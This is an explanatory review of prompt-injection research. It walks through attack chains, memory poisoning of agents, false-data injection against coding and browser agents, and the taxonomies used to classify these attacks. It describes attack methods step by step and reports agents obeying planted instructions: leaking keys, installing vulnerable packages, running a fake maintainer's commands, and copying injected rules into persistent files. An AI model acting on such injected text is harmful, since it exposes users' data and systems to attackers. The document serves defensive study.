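Khan's issue title made Claude run a command in every test, but most injected prompts are less reliable. The application may never open the page or email that contains the prompt. The language model may read the prompt and ignore it, or save it to memory and never load it again. Even if the model follows the prompt, a filter or a cautious user may block the last step. Since 2025, several teams have run experiments that check each of these steps separately.

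### Multiplying the chances

Suppose an attack has $n$ steps and fails if any one of them fails. Its chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

where $p_1$ is the chance that the first step works, and each later $p_i$ is the chance that step $i$ works given that all the earlier ones did. The formula for the spread of Morris II was a case with two steps. If an attack has five steps and each works 70% of the time, it succeeds in $0.7^5 \approx 0.168$ of attempts, or about 17%. With three such steps the figure is 34%, and with two it is 49%. An attacker therefore gains by finding a route that needs fewer steps.

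The rule applies to steps an attack needs, and not every promptware stage is necessary. An attacker may add a jailbreak because it makes the later steps more likely to work. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) cites an example from InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark. Injected instructions succeeded against an agent based on GPT-4 24% of the time, and 47% of the time when the attacker added a "hacking prompt", which could count as an additional stage.

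Persistence can also help by giving the attacker more attempts. An attack with a 17% chance of success would work at least once in four independent attempts about 52% of the time. Real attempts are seldom independent, though, because a model that ignores a text once is likely to ignore it again.

### Hundreds of thousands of emails to one assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment of this kind, a public contest that Microsoft and its partners ran from December 2024 to April 2025. Contestants emailed a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message to a certain address without its user's approval. One successful entry read like a note from a stressed colleague who offered pizza and beer in return for a quick confirmation email.

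The contest had four levels. In the first two, the user asked for a summary of recent emails, which always included the attacker's email. In the other two, the user asked about a topic, so a search also had to return the attacker's email. In the fourth level, the attacker also had to get the assistant to find a profit forecast in another email and include it in the message. The assistant used either Microsoft's Phi-3 or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and each task had its own defence.

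The first phase drew about 371,000 submissions. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Step | Submissions remaining | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The contestant submitted the email | 371,000 | |
| The software retrieved it | 362,000 | 98% |
| The defence did not flag it | 180,000 | 50% |
| The model called the email tool | 7,200 | 4% |
| The address was correct | 6,100 | 85% |
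| The content was correct | 3,000 | 49% |

Multiplying the percentages gives a success rate of about 0.8%. Half of the retrieved emails got past the defence, but the model did nothing with 96% of those. In the promptware model, retrieval completes initial access and the last three steps all belong to one stage, the action on objective, so counting stages would not show at which step most of these attacks failed.

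The organisers also recorded that the model called the tool for 34,000 of the 183,000 emails that a defence had flagged (19%), compared with 4% of unflagged emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as a trade-off, in which text that works well on the model is also easier to detect. Part of the gap may instead come from spotlighting, a defence that marks outside text so that the model will distrust it but doesn't flag anything. Emails that faced only spotlighting probably count as unflagged, and they rarely worked with Phi-3.

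Whatever the cause, the steps were not independent, so multiplying their overall rates doesn't give the share of emails that passed both. The model called the tool for about 11% of all retrieved emails. Multiplying that by the 50% that escaped detection predicts a share of 5.7%, but the actual share was 2%.

Although 0.8% of emails succeeded, a much higher share of teams eventually succeeded at the fourth level with GPT-4o-mini, so the low rate per email doesn't mean the assistant was safe from a determined attacker.

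| Defence | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% |
| TaskTracker, which reads the model's internal activity | 44% |
| A second language model as judge | 32% |
| All of these together | 17% |

Across all levels, teams that beat the text classifier averaged 89 failed submissions before succeeding, and teams that beat the judge averaged 506. The contest told teams which steps each email had passed, information a real attacker would rarely have.

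The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase with only the first two levels. Hashmi and colleagues report that the share of fully successful emails fell from 0.81% to 0.34%. No submission beat GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were active. The organisers changed several defences at once, so they can't tell how much each contributed.

Both contest models are now old, and in a revised version of the paper, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the contestants' prompts on newer ones. The attacks worked 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5. These rates are so much higher than 0.8% partly because the replay counted only unauthorised tool calls and left out the earlier steps. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new prompts based on techniques from the contest. Of these, 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. OpenAI has since released newer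 models.

### Stored, recalled and obeyed

Attacks through memory suit this kind of measurement because they take place over more than one conversation. SpAIware, the first well-known attack of this type, showed in 2024 that ChatGPT could save and follow a planted instruction, but not how often. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides the process into writing, retrieval and use. An agent that retrieves a planted memory may still reject it as inconsistent, or give more weight to other evidence.

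*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured storage and the final result in the MINJA attack. MINJA targets agents whose users share one memory of past requests and the agent's reasoning about them. For each new request, the software retrieves the most similar records as examples.

The attacker, an ordinary user of a medical agent, asks about patient A and claims that A's data is now stored under patient B. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning, and the software saves it. The attacker then repeats the question with shorter and shorter versions of the claim until the claim is gone from the request but remains in the reasoning. The saved record now looks like a normal question about A, and anyone who later asks about A may receive B's prescription.

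On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of later questions about the victim led to the wrong reasoning. Dong and colleagues measured the second figure after submitting 10 or 15 malicious requests for each victim, whether or not every request had worked. It therefore already includes any failures to store a record, and multiplying the two figures would count those failures twice.

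Storage succeeded at a rate of at least 96% in all six test settings. The final success rate varied from 57% on one set of hospital records to 99% in a shopping task. In a smaller test on the same hospital records, the final success rate fell from 69% to 31% as the number of harmless requests rose from 25 to 100. The similar wording of questions about different patients may have made the malicious records harder to retrieve. In the shopping task and on a second set of hospital records, the harmless requests made little difference.

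These results depend heavily on the shared memory. If each user had a separate memory, the attacker would first have to get into the victim's account. The main tests also used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an attack called GhostWriter. Agents stored the planted text 98% of the time on average. Agents using ChatGPT or DeepSeek retrieved it about 94% of the time on average, but the rate was as low as 57% in another combination. Agents acted on the text 60% of the time.

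*Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) finds that agents become more useful but also easier to attack when they retrieve more records, so retrieving fewer is not an easy way to lower these rates. According to *MemPoison* (2026), filters that check records before storage become much less effective when an attacker spreads the harmful content over several records or designs it to take effect only after a trigger.

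#### Planted instructions in coding agents

*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in July 2026. Both load a file of standing instructions at the start of each session, and that file can refer to others. The researchers planted one of three instructions in these files. The first told the agent to make every new program print the user's private login key. The second told it to install an outdated software package with known flaws, and the third told it to recommend a particular credit card.

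In one test, the agent did a relevant task, then an unrelated one, then another relevant one. The researchers recorded how often it followed the instruction in the two relevant sessions and whether the instruction was still in the files at the end.

| Model | Followed the instruction | Instruction still present |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | 50% |
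| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 73% |

Opus 4.7 never added the key-printing code and never recommended the card. It often warned the user about the planted text but usually left it in the file, where a less careful model might follow it in a later session. GPT-5.2 never installed the outdated package, but not because it recognised an attack. It told the user to install it and copied the instruction into the file that Codex always loads, so the attack failed in that session but became more persistent.

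An early success could also make a later one more likely. Haiku added the key-printing code in 60% of first sessions and 100% of second sessions, apparently because the same code in an existing file made the addition look less suspicious. It installed the outdated package in 80% of first sessions and 10% of second sessions, mainly because the package was already installed by then.

Each figure for a single instruction comes from only ten trials. In a separate test under what seem to be the same conditions, Haiku added the key-printing code in 80% of first sessions, compared with 60% here.

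The table also leaves out the first step, because the researchers put the instructions into the files themselves. They found it difficult to get the agents to write the instructions there by showing them outside text. If outside text got into the files one time in twenty, for example, and the agent then followed it half the time, the whole attack would succeed in 2.5% of attempts.

In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) let agents save the planted rules themselves. They then removed the source and gave the agent an ordinary task in a new session. In one case, a note about expenses led the agent to name the wrong company as the recipient of a reimbursement. Once an agent had saved a rule from outside content, it followed the rule 59% to 76% of the time, depending on the product and model. On average, in 56% of cases with a saved rule, the agent followed the rule while completing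 the user's task and otherwise behaving normally, so the user would have had little reason to check.

The main tests made it fairly easy to get the agent to save the instructions. The user's request told the agent to adopt a working convention, and when it saved nothing, the researchers asked once more. These tests also used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are no longer current. A smaller test used a newer model, Claude Haiku 5.5, with the instructions hidden in an image on a web page and only one chance to save them. The model saved the rule 52.5% of the time and made the attacker's choice in 40% of all trials, compared with 2.5% when the image was clean.

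In another test, agents worked through four unrelated sessions before the relevant task. Among those that had saved the rule at the start, the share that followed it fell from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini.

### One success rate for different events

*Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a July review by Siddik (2026), compares published success rates ranging from 24% to 98%. InjecAgent's 24% counts attacks that made the agent act. GhostWriter's 98% is the rate at which injections were stored, which does no harm by itself. Siddik's chart marks this difference, but the range alone does not show it.

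Counting only figures for the final action narrows the range considerably, to between 24% for InjecAgent and 70% for MINJA. The review gives MINJA's success rates as 95% for storage and 70% for the final action, somewhat below the MINJA paper's own averages. GhostWriter's 60% may not be comparable, because *When Agents Remember Too Much* describes it as the rate of action after retrieval. The other figures come from different agents and tasks, so they don't show which attack is more dangerous.

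### False data instead of false instructions

All the attacks described so far try to make an agent follow an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that instead falsify a fact the agent relies on and let it continue with the user's task.

In one example, a programmer tells a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended on GitHub. The agent reads the discussion as structured data, with separate fields for each comment's author and text. GitHub fills in the author, but anyone can write the text. The attacker posts a comment whose text imitates the end of one comment and the start of another by the maintainer. The agent mistakes the imitation for a separate, genuine comment from the maintainer and runs the command in it.

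The paper writes the difference formally. Let $I$ be the legitimate instructions, $D_T$ the data an agent can trust, such as the author field, and $D_U$ the data that outsiders control. The attacker adds a text $A$ to $D_U$. In ordinary prompt injection, the model behaves roughly as if $A$ were part of the instructions:

$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \parallel A)) \approx LLM(I \parallel A, (D_T, D_U))$$

In agent data injection, it behaves as if $A$ were part of the trusted data:

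$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \parallel A)) \approx LLM(I, (D_T \parallel A, D_U))$$

Prompt injection can work even when the imitation is inexact, whereas SQL injection requires the exact punctuation that the database recognises. GPT-5.2 accepted false fields in 42% of tests when the software had marked the attacker's quotation marks as plain text, and in 39% when the attacker used dollar signs instead.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on released products. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI ran commands from a fake maintainer and, after reading a fake record of a code review, merged malicious code. Browser agents identify the buttons on a page by number, so a product review could include a fake "Read More" button with the number of the real "Buy Now" button. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and an open-source agent called Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's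 ChatGPT Atlas, which gives buttons random identifiers.

Some of these products asked the user for approval first, but that offered little protection. Claude in Chrome said only that it wanted to click something, and the coding agents told the user that the maintainer had advised running the commands.

#### Results against existing defences

The researchers then tested 108 data injections on an agent that used GPT-5.2. Without any added defence, 49.1% succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 ordinary injections from AgentDojo, an existing benchmark.

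| Added defence | How it works | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Compares the agent's actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans the task before reading outside text | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Makes the data format harder to imitate | 28.7% |
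| CaMeL, no policy | Keeps outside text from the model that chooses tools | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls with written rules | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Tracks indirect influence as well | 0% |

Prompt Guard detected none of the data injections, which contained no suspicious instructions. AlignmentCheck did little because the agent was still doing what the user had asked. Strict CaMeL stopped every attack but reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. With random field names, the agent completed 83.3%.

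The gap between 49.1% and 0.2% probably overstates the new method's advantage, because AgentDojo's injections are well known and follow fixed patterns. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that at most 0.2% of attacks on such benchmarks succeeded against GPT-5, but 23% of the contestants' prompts did. A fairer test would compare data injection with ordinary injections that people had written for the same agent. The results for Prompt Guard and AlignmentCheck are stronger evidence for the method, because nearly as many data injections succeeded with either defense as with none.

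#### A low stage count

Under a strict reading of the promptware model, the false GitHub comment has two stages: the text enters the context window, and the agent runs the command. The attacker doesn't need a jailbreak, because the model doesn't have to go against anyone's instructions. Brodt and colleagues count overriding the model's instructions as a third stage in the 2023 attacks by Greshake and colleagues.

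Someone applying the stage definitions more loosely could count four stages in the same attack. The user had told the agent to trust only the maintainer, so using a false author name might count as bypassing a control. The comment also stays on GitHub, which might count as persistence.

The count also leaves out preparation. To imitate a record of the agent's own tool calls, an attacker must know the hidden markers around them, which the researchers found using jailbreaks. An attacker could do this on their own account, long before the victim's agent reads anything.

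All six models in the study (GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) accepted false data in at least 31% of the tests that used JSON, a common data format. These models date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. Gadgil and colleagues tested two of those, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but only with planted instructions. Opus 4.7 refused to print a login key, but that doesn't show whether it would notice false data, such as a wrong author name.

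## 2025–2026: other ways to divide an attack

The false GitHub comment could have two stages or four, depending on how strictly a reader applies the promptware model. Using a different model can change the count even more. EchoLeak, the 2025 email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, has four stages in the promptware model, five in two other models and about nine in a fourth.

### EchoLeak in four models

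NVIDIA's September 2025 post *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* divides attacks on AI applications into five stages. In recon, the attacker learns how the application works. In poison, the attacker plants text or other data where the application will pick it up. Hijack begins when the language model reads that data and does what the attacker wants. In persist, the data stays in a conversation, a memory or a shared store. Impact is the resulting harm. A further branch, iterate/pivot, applies mainly to agents that plan their own actions. It covers spreading to other users, replacing the agent's goals and setting up command and control (C2).

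MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) catalogues methods for attacking AI systems. MITRE is a US non-profit that also maintains the CVE list of software flaws. Release 2026.07 of *ATLAS* has sixteen tactics. MITRE defines each tactic as an attacker's goal, such as avoiding detection or stealing data.

| Part of the attack | Lockheed Martin (2011) | Promptware (2026) | NVIDIA (2025) | ATLAS (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
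| Studying Copilot and its filters | Reconnaissance | – | Recon | Reconnaissance, AI Model Access |
| Preparing the email and a server | Weaponization | – | – | Resource Development, AI Attack Staging |
| Getting the email to Copilot | Delivery | Initial access | Poison | Initial Access |
| Getting past the classifier | – | – | – | Defense Evasion |
| Making Copilot pick out secrets | Exploitation | Privilege escalation | Hijack | Collection |
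| The email staying in the mailbox | – | Persistence | Persist | Persistence |
| Sending the data out | Actions on objectives | Action on objective | Impact | Exfiltration |
| **Count** | **5 of 7** | **4 of 5 in January, 4 of 7 in February** | **5 of 5** | **9 of 16** |

The February promptware codes come from Brodt and colleagues. The others come from applying each model's definitions to the attack that Reddy and Gujral describe.

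Most of the variation in the counts comes from what the attacker does before sending the email. Lockheed Martin's model has two phases for this, NVIDIA's has one stage and ATLAS has four tactics, while the promptware model has none. Without these steps, the counts would be three for Lockheed Martin, four for NVIDIA, five for ATLAS and still four for promptware.

The models also differ on the stored email. In the 2011 model, installation means leaving a backdoor on a machine, and an email in a mailbox is not one, so EchoLeak has no installation phase. It also has no C2 phase, because the image address carries data out but brings no new instructions in. Under the 2011 model, an intrusion that lacks two phases has failed, yet EchoLeak obtained the data. The attacker didn't need a foothold on the network, because Copilot was already there and could read the files. NVIDIA describes a similar attack,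 in which someone hides instructions in a forum post that a company's assistant later retrieves. It considers persistence automatic while the post stays in the database.

Privilege escalation is the most doubtful of the four promptware codes. In ATLAS, it means gaining higher-level permissions on a system or network, and Copilot's permissions never changed. NVIDIA's hijack stage avoids this problem because a hijack occurs whenever the language model follows the attacker's instructions, whether or not it had to break a rule.

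The ATLAS total could be from eight to eleven. Someone applying the categories strictly would drop persistence, as with the other models. Someone applying them more loosely would add privilege escalation, because an outsider gained the use of an employee's access, and execution, which MITRE defines as running malicious code. That definition leaves open whether an English sentence counts as code.

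How complete an attack appears also depends on how many stages a model has. EchoLeak counts as a complete attack in NVIDIA's model. It went from four of five stages in January to four of seven in the February promptware model, although no new facts about the attack had emerged.

Pillar Security's *The AI Kill Chain* has only four steps, because it treats C2 and lateral movement as things that happen when an agent makes a series of tool calls. Zenity Labs' post on EchoLeak lists seven techniques, which are smaller units than stages. For example, two of them, abusing a trusted site and loading an image, describe how the data got out.

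A model can also change while the attacks stay the same. Twelve of the sixteen ATLAS tactics date from January 2022 or earlier. MITRE added privilege escalation and credential access in October 2023, C2 in April 2024 and lateral movement in October 2025. Someone who classified each attack by the tactics listed when it was published would find no lateral movement before October 2025, although Morris II had copied itself between mailboxes in March 2024. The same problem affects ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the April release split one tactic, Defense Evasion, into two, so an intrusion that includes both halves now counts as having one more tactic than before.

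### Stages and defences

Dividing an attack into stages works better for planning defences than for measuring attacks. NVIDIA uses its forum example to plan defences. The company that runs the assistant could strip invisible characters from forum posts before storing them, which would disrupt the poison stage. It could process outside posts and internal documents in separate calls to the language model, so that a hijacked model would have nothing confidential to send. It could log the source of each retrieved passage, which would make the malicious post easier to find and delete. It could also remove web addresses from the assistant's answers.

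Brodt and colleagues review twenty-one kinds of defence and assign them to the promptware stages. They find none aimed at reconnaissance, three each for C2 and lateral movement, and seven for the final action. They introduce all three C2 defences under other stages, so none is specific to C2. For example, filters that look for injected text could also check the pages a compromised assistant fetches instructions from.

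They conclude that researchers have concentrated on the first two stages. The review introduces only eight kinds under those stages, so the imbalance is clearer in the number of published works. Of the thirty-five works cited in their summary table, nineteen concern privilege escalation and four concern initial access. These proportions are rough because the works are examples, not the result of a systematic search.

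The gap at reconnaissance depends partly on how the stage is defined. NVIDIA lists defences against recon, such as restricting who can use an application, removing technical details from its error messages and watching for users who probe it. These defences target a person who explores the application before the attack, not injected text that explores it after entry. Giving an agent fewer tools would leave injected text less to find, but Brodt and colleagues list that measure under lateral movement. Only one of their thirty-six attacks included reconnaissance, so the gap is probably not urgent.

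The same defence can also belong to different stages in different attack models. CaMeL, which keeps outside text away from the language model that chooses tools, counts as a defence against initial access in the promptware review and against hijack in NVIDIA's list. A company that compares its defences with both lists could find a gap in one but not the other.

Brodt and colleagues also rate each defence on how much it restricts the application, how hard it is to install and how much upkeep it needs. They distinguish measures that prevent a stage from those that only make it less likely or limit the damage, and find that all the preventive ones make the application noticeably less useful. Although these ratings are judgements rather than test results, they agree with the experiments on false data, where the strict version of CaMeL stopped every attack but left the agent unable to complete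 most ordinary tasks.

ATLAS is more useful as a shared vocabulary, especially for rehearsing attacks. MITRE (2026) describes a project that produced guidance and code for such rehearsals. The first scenarios included prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and the code lets testers choose which language model to attack.

### Describing an attack by its parts

*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, by Jeremy McHugh of Preamble, divides a single attack or test case into seven components rather than a sequence of events. McHugh points out that specialists describe older software attacks by their components but usually record a prompt injection as a piece of text, so two injections with the same design can look unrelated because their wording differs.

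| Component | What it does | Matching promptware stages |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Surrounds the instruction with harmless-looking material | Initial access |
| Delivery vector | Brings the text in, directly or indirectly | Initial access |
| Concealment | Hides the text from people or filters | Initial access |
| Context-break | Makes the model treat its earlier task as finished | None listed |
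| Privilege escalation | Gets past a refusal, or misuses access the agent already has | Privilege escalation |
| Payload | States what the attacker wants | Reconnaissance, persistence, C2, lateral movement, action on objective |
| Return channel | Carries the results to the attacker | C2, action on objective |

The number of components doesn't determine the number of stages, because three components can belong to one stage and the payload alone can belong to five. Persistence has its own entry in the record, outside the seven.

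The components include details that the stages omit. EchoLeak's email repeated its instructions under many topic headings so that Copilot would retrieve it for a wider range of questions. In the promptware model, this repetition is part of initial access. McHugh discusses it under the delivery vector, as a way to make retrieval more likely, and a tester could vary it separately.

McHugh's privilege escalation component also separates two things that Brodt and colleagues put in one column: alignment bypass, which means overcoming a model's refusal, and capability abuse, which means using permissions the agent already has. McHugh codes EchoLeak as mainly capability abuse. For the same step, Zenity Labs lists a jailbreak, because the email replaced Copilot's own instructions with new ones, and Brodt and colleagues list "auto RAG mix".

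McHugh drew on earlier frameworks and applied his model to four public cases, which is very little data. One case is malware that someone uploaded to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning website, in June 2025. It contained text meant to make an AI analysis tool report finding nothing harmful, but the text failed against the models that the security company Check Point tested. This attempt would look unremarkable if it were described only by a stage count of two or three. The component record also includes the target, a security tool, and the fact that the attacker needed no return channel, so an analyst could search for similar attempts with different wording.

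McHugh gives coders rules for assigning labels but does not report testing whether two coders would agree, and he expects them to differ over where one objective ends and the next begins. He also cites another team's study, in which a taxonomy of jailbreaks raised GPT-5's detection rate from 65.9% to 78.0%. He acknowledges that this result supports structured labels in general, not his seven components.

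Dividing an attack into components works well for building tests because a tester can change only the concealment and keep the request and the delivery route the same. If a filter catches the plain version but misses the concealed one, the tester knows which weakness to fix.

### Classifying the wording

PIAtlas, the taxonomy by Damianakis and Psounis, covers a smaller part of an attack. It classifies only how the attacker constructed the text of a single injected instruction. It leaves out the delivery route, the attacker's goal and how the attacker finds wording that works.

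The reason for concentrating on construction is the number of possible texts. For an injection of $k$ tokens and a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, that number is $|V|^k$. With 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, it is

$$(10^5)^{50} = 10^{250}$$

which is far too many to test one by one. Damianakis and Psounis argue that successful injections follow a small number of strategies, so testers could cover the strategies instead.

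The six classes correspond to features of a text that can influence whether a language model complies: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily a reader or filter can recognise it, the reason given for complying, the imagined situation or role, and the form of the answer. One text can belong to several classes. For example, a fake system message that also claims to be urgent would combine a false source with a reason to comply.

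The study merged twenty public datasets into a collection of 444,498 different instructions. Language models labelled thousands of these, citing the words behind each label, and people checked the labelling. In another test, a computer grouped the texts without using the labels. The agreement between these groups and the taxonomy was about halfway between chance and a perfect match. This suggests the classes reflect real differences in the text, but it doesn't show whether two people would label an attack the same way.

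Attacks in the data usually combine several techniques from only a few of the classes. Attackers in Microsoft's email contest also favoured strategies that standard tests under-represent. However, most contest entries in the collection failed, so a strategy's popularity does not show that it works.

This approach would miss the main change that Brodt and colleagues report. Most of the increase in stages they describe comes from persistence and lateral movement, but Damianakis and Psounis treat planted memories and injections passed between agents as new ways to deliver familiar wording. If an attacker moved the same sentence from a web page into an assistant's memory, the attack could gain a stage in Brodt and colleagues' scheme without changing anything in Damianakis and Psounis's.

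### The user's task and the application

The same sentence can be an attack in one context and a proper instruction in another. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains an instruction to send a finished report to an address. An agent should send the report if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions, but not if the user asked for a summary. The paper therefore treats the injected instruction, the user's task, and the application's rules, tools and memory as one unit.

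They describe each attack along nine dimensions, with two categories in each:

- Does the application treat the source as trusted?
- Does the attack arrive in one piece or several?
- Can the user see it?
- Could a person understand it without decoding it?
- Does it depend on a condition?
- Does it change the agent itself, for example its memory?
- Is it on the same topic as the user's request?
- Does it affect which tools the agent chooses, or only the content?
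- Does the agent still complete the user's task?

Some of these distinctions do not match the promptware stages. The calendar attack on Gemini waited until the user said "thanks". Brodt and colleagues code this delay as privilege escalation, while Chang and colleagues would record it as a condition, which need not involve overcoming any restriction. Chang and colleagues also count pieces separately from steps. If one web page tells a coding agent to start a server, open it to the internet and send the attacker its address, the attack has three steps but only one piece. If a second page supplies the later instructions, the same three steps arrive in two pieces, and a filter that checks each page separately may flag neither.

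The team, most of whom work at Microsoft, applied the dimensions to six documented attacks on real products and to nine sets of test cases. Together, the test sets left 13% of the possible pairs of categories untested. Nine dimensions with two categories each give $\binom{9}{2} \times 4 = 144$ pairs, so about 19 were untested. Covering every pair would still leave many of the $2^9 = 512$ full combinations untested.

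Chang and colleagues also built software that uses fixed rules and a language model to label test cases, and compared its labels with human ones. In a further experiment, they generated variants of forty cases from the AgentDojo benchmark. Some variants exposed successful attacks that the original cases had missed.

The dimensions are most useful for checking what a defence covers. A defence that restricts text from untrusted sources may stop a malicious document from triggering an action immediately. But if the document plants a rule in the agent's memory, that rule may return later as trusted text. A developer whose assistant has a memory would also need to control what it saves, and a success rate averaged over all injections could hide this need.

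### The comparison with malware

Calling prompt injection a form of malware suggests that an attacker plans a campaign and carries out each stage. In EchoLeak, Microsoft's software carried out much of the attack, and Willison attributes the attack to the application's design, which met all three conditions of his "lethal trifecta". On this view, the promptware count includes features of the application as if they were the attacker's steps.

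ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, is an even clearer case. According to Brodt and colleagues, an attacker could spend $5 on an expired web domain that was still on the approved list and have customer records sent there. The attacker had to notice the domain, but the outdated list made the theft possible.

Attackers still plan, though. The researchers behind EchoLeak wrote an email that would match many questions, set up a server on Microsoft's Azure cloud and found ways past three defences. The promptware model counts little of this work, because it has no stage for preparation and treats evasion as part of the other stages. The four stages it counts for EchoLeak therefore include Microsoft's storage of the email but leave out much of the planning. The malware comparison fits ChatGPT ZombAI better, since Rehberger designed its control channel himself and had to work around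 OpenAI's restrictions to keep it running.

Brodt and colleagues take the application's design into account and cite Willison's three conditions. Their main practical argument is that defenders should assume initial access will succeed and concentrate on what follows. The contest on Microsoft's simulated assistant supports this, because some teams eventually got through even with all the defences active. Filters still have some use, since very few individual emails succeeded.

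The argument also doesn't depend on the comparison with malware. NVIDIA gives the same advice, "Assume prompt injection", and David C reaches a similar conclusion by treating the language model as a confusable deputy. The comparison gives security teams familiar terms for an unfamiliar kind of attack, but it can make a rising stage count look like growing skill among attackers, even if the count rose because companies added memory and tools to their products.

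One of NVIDIA's measures would help against EchoLeak on either view. If Copilot had processed outside emails and internal files in separate calls, the call that read the malicious email would have contained no secrets to leak. But Copilot could not then have answered employees' questions that depended on both.
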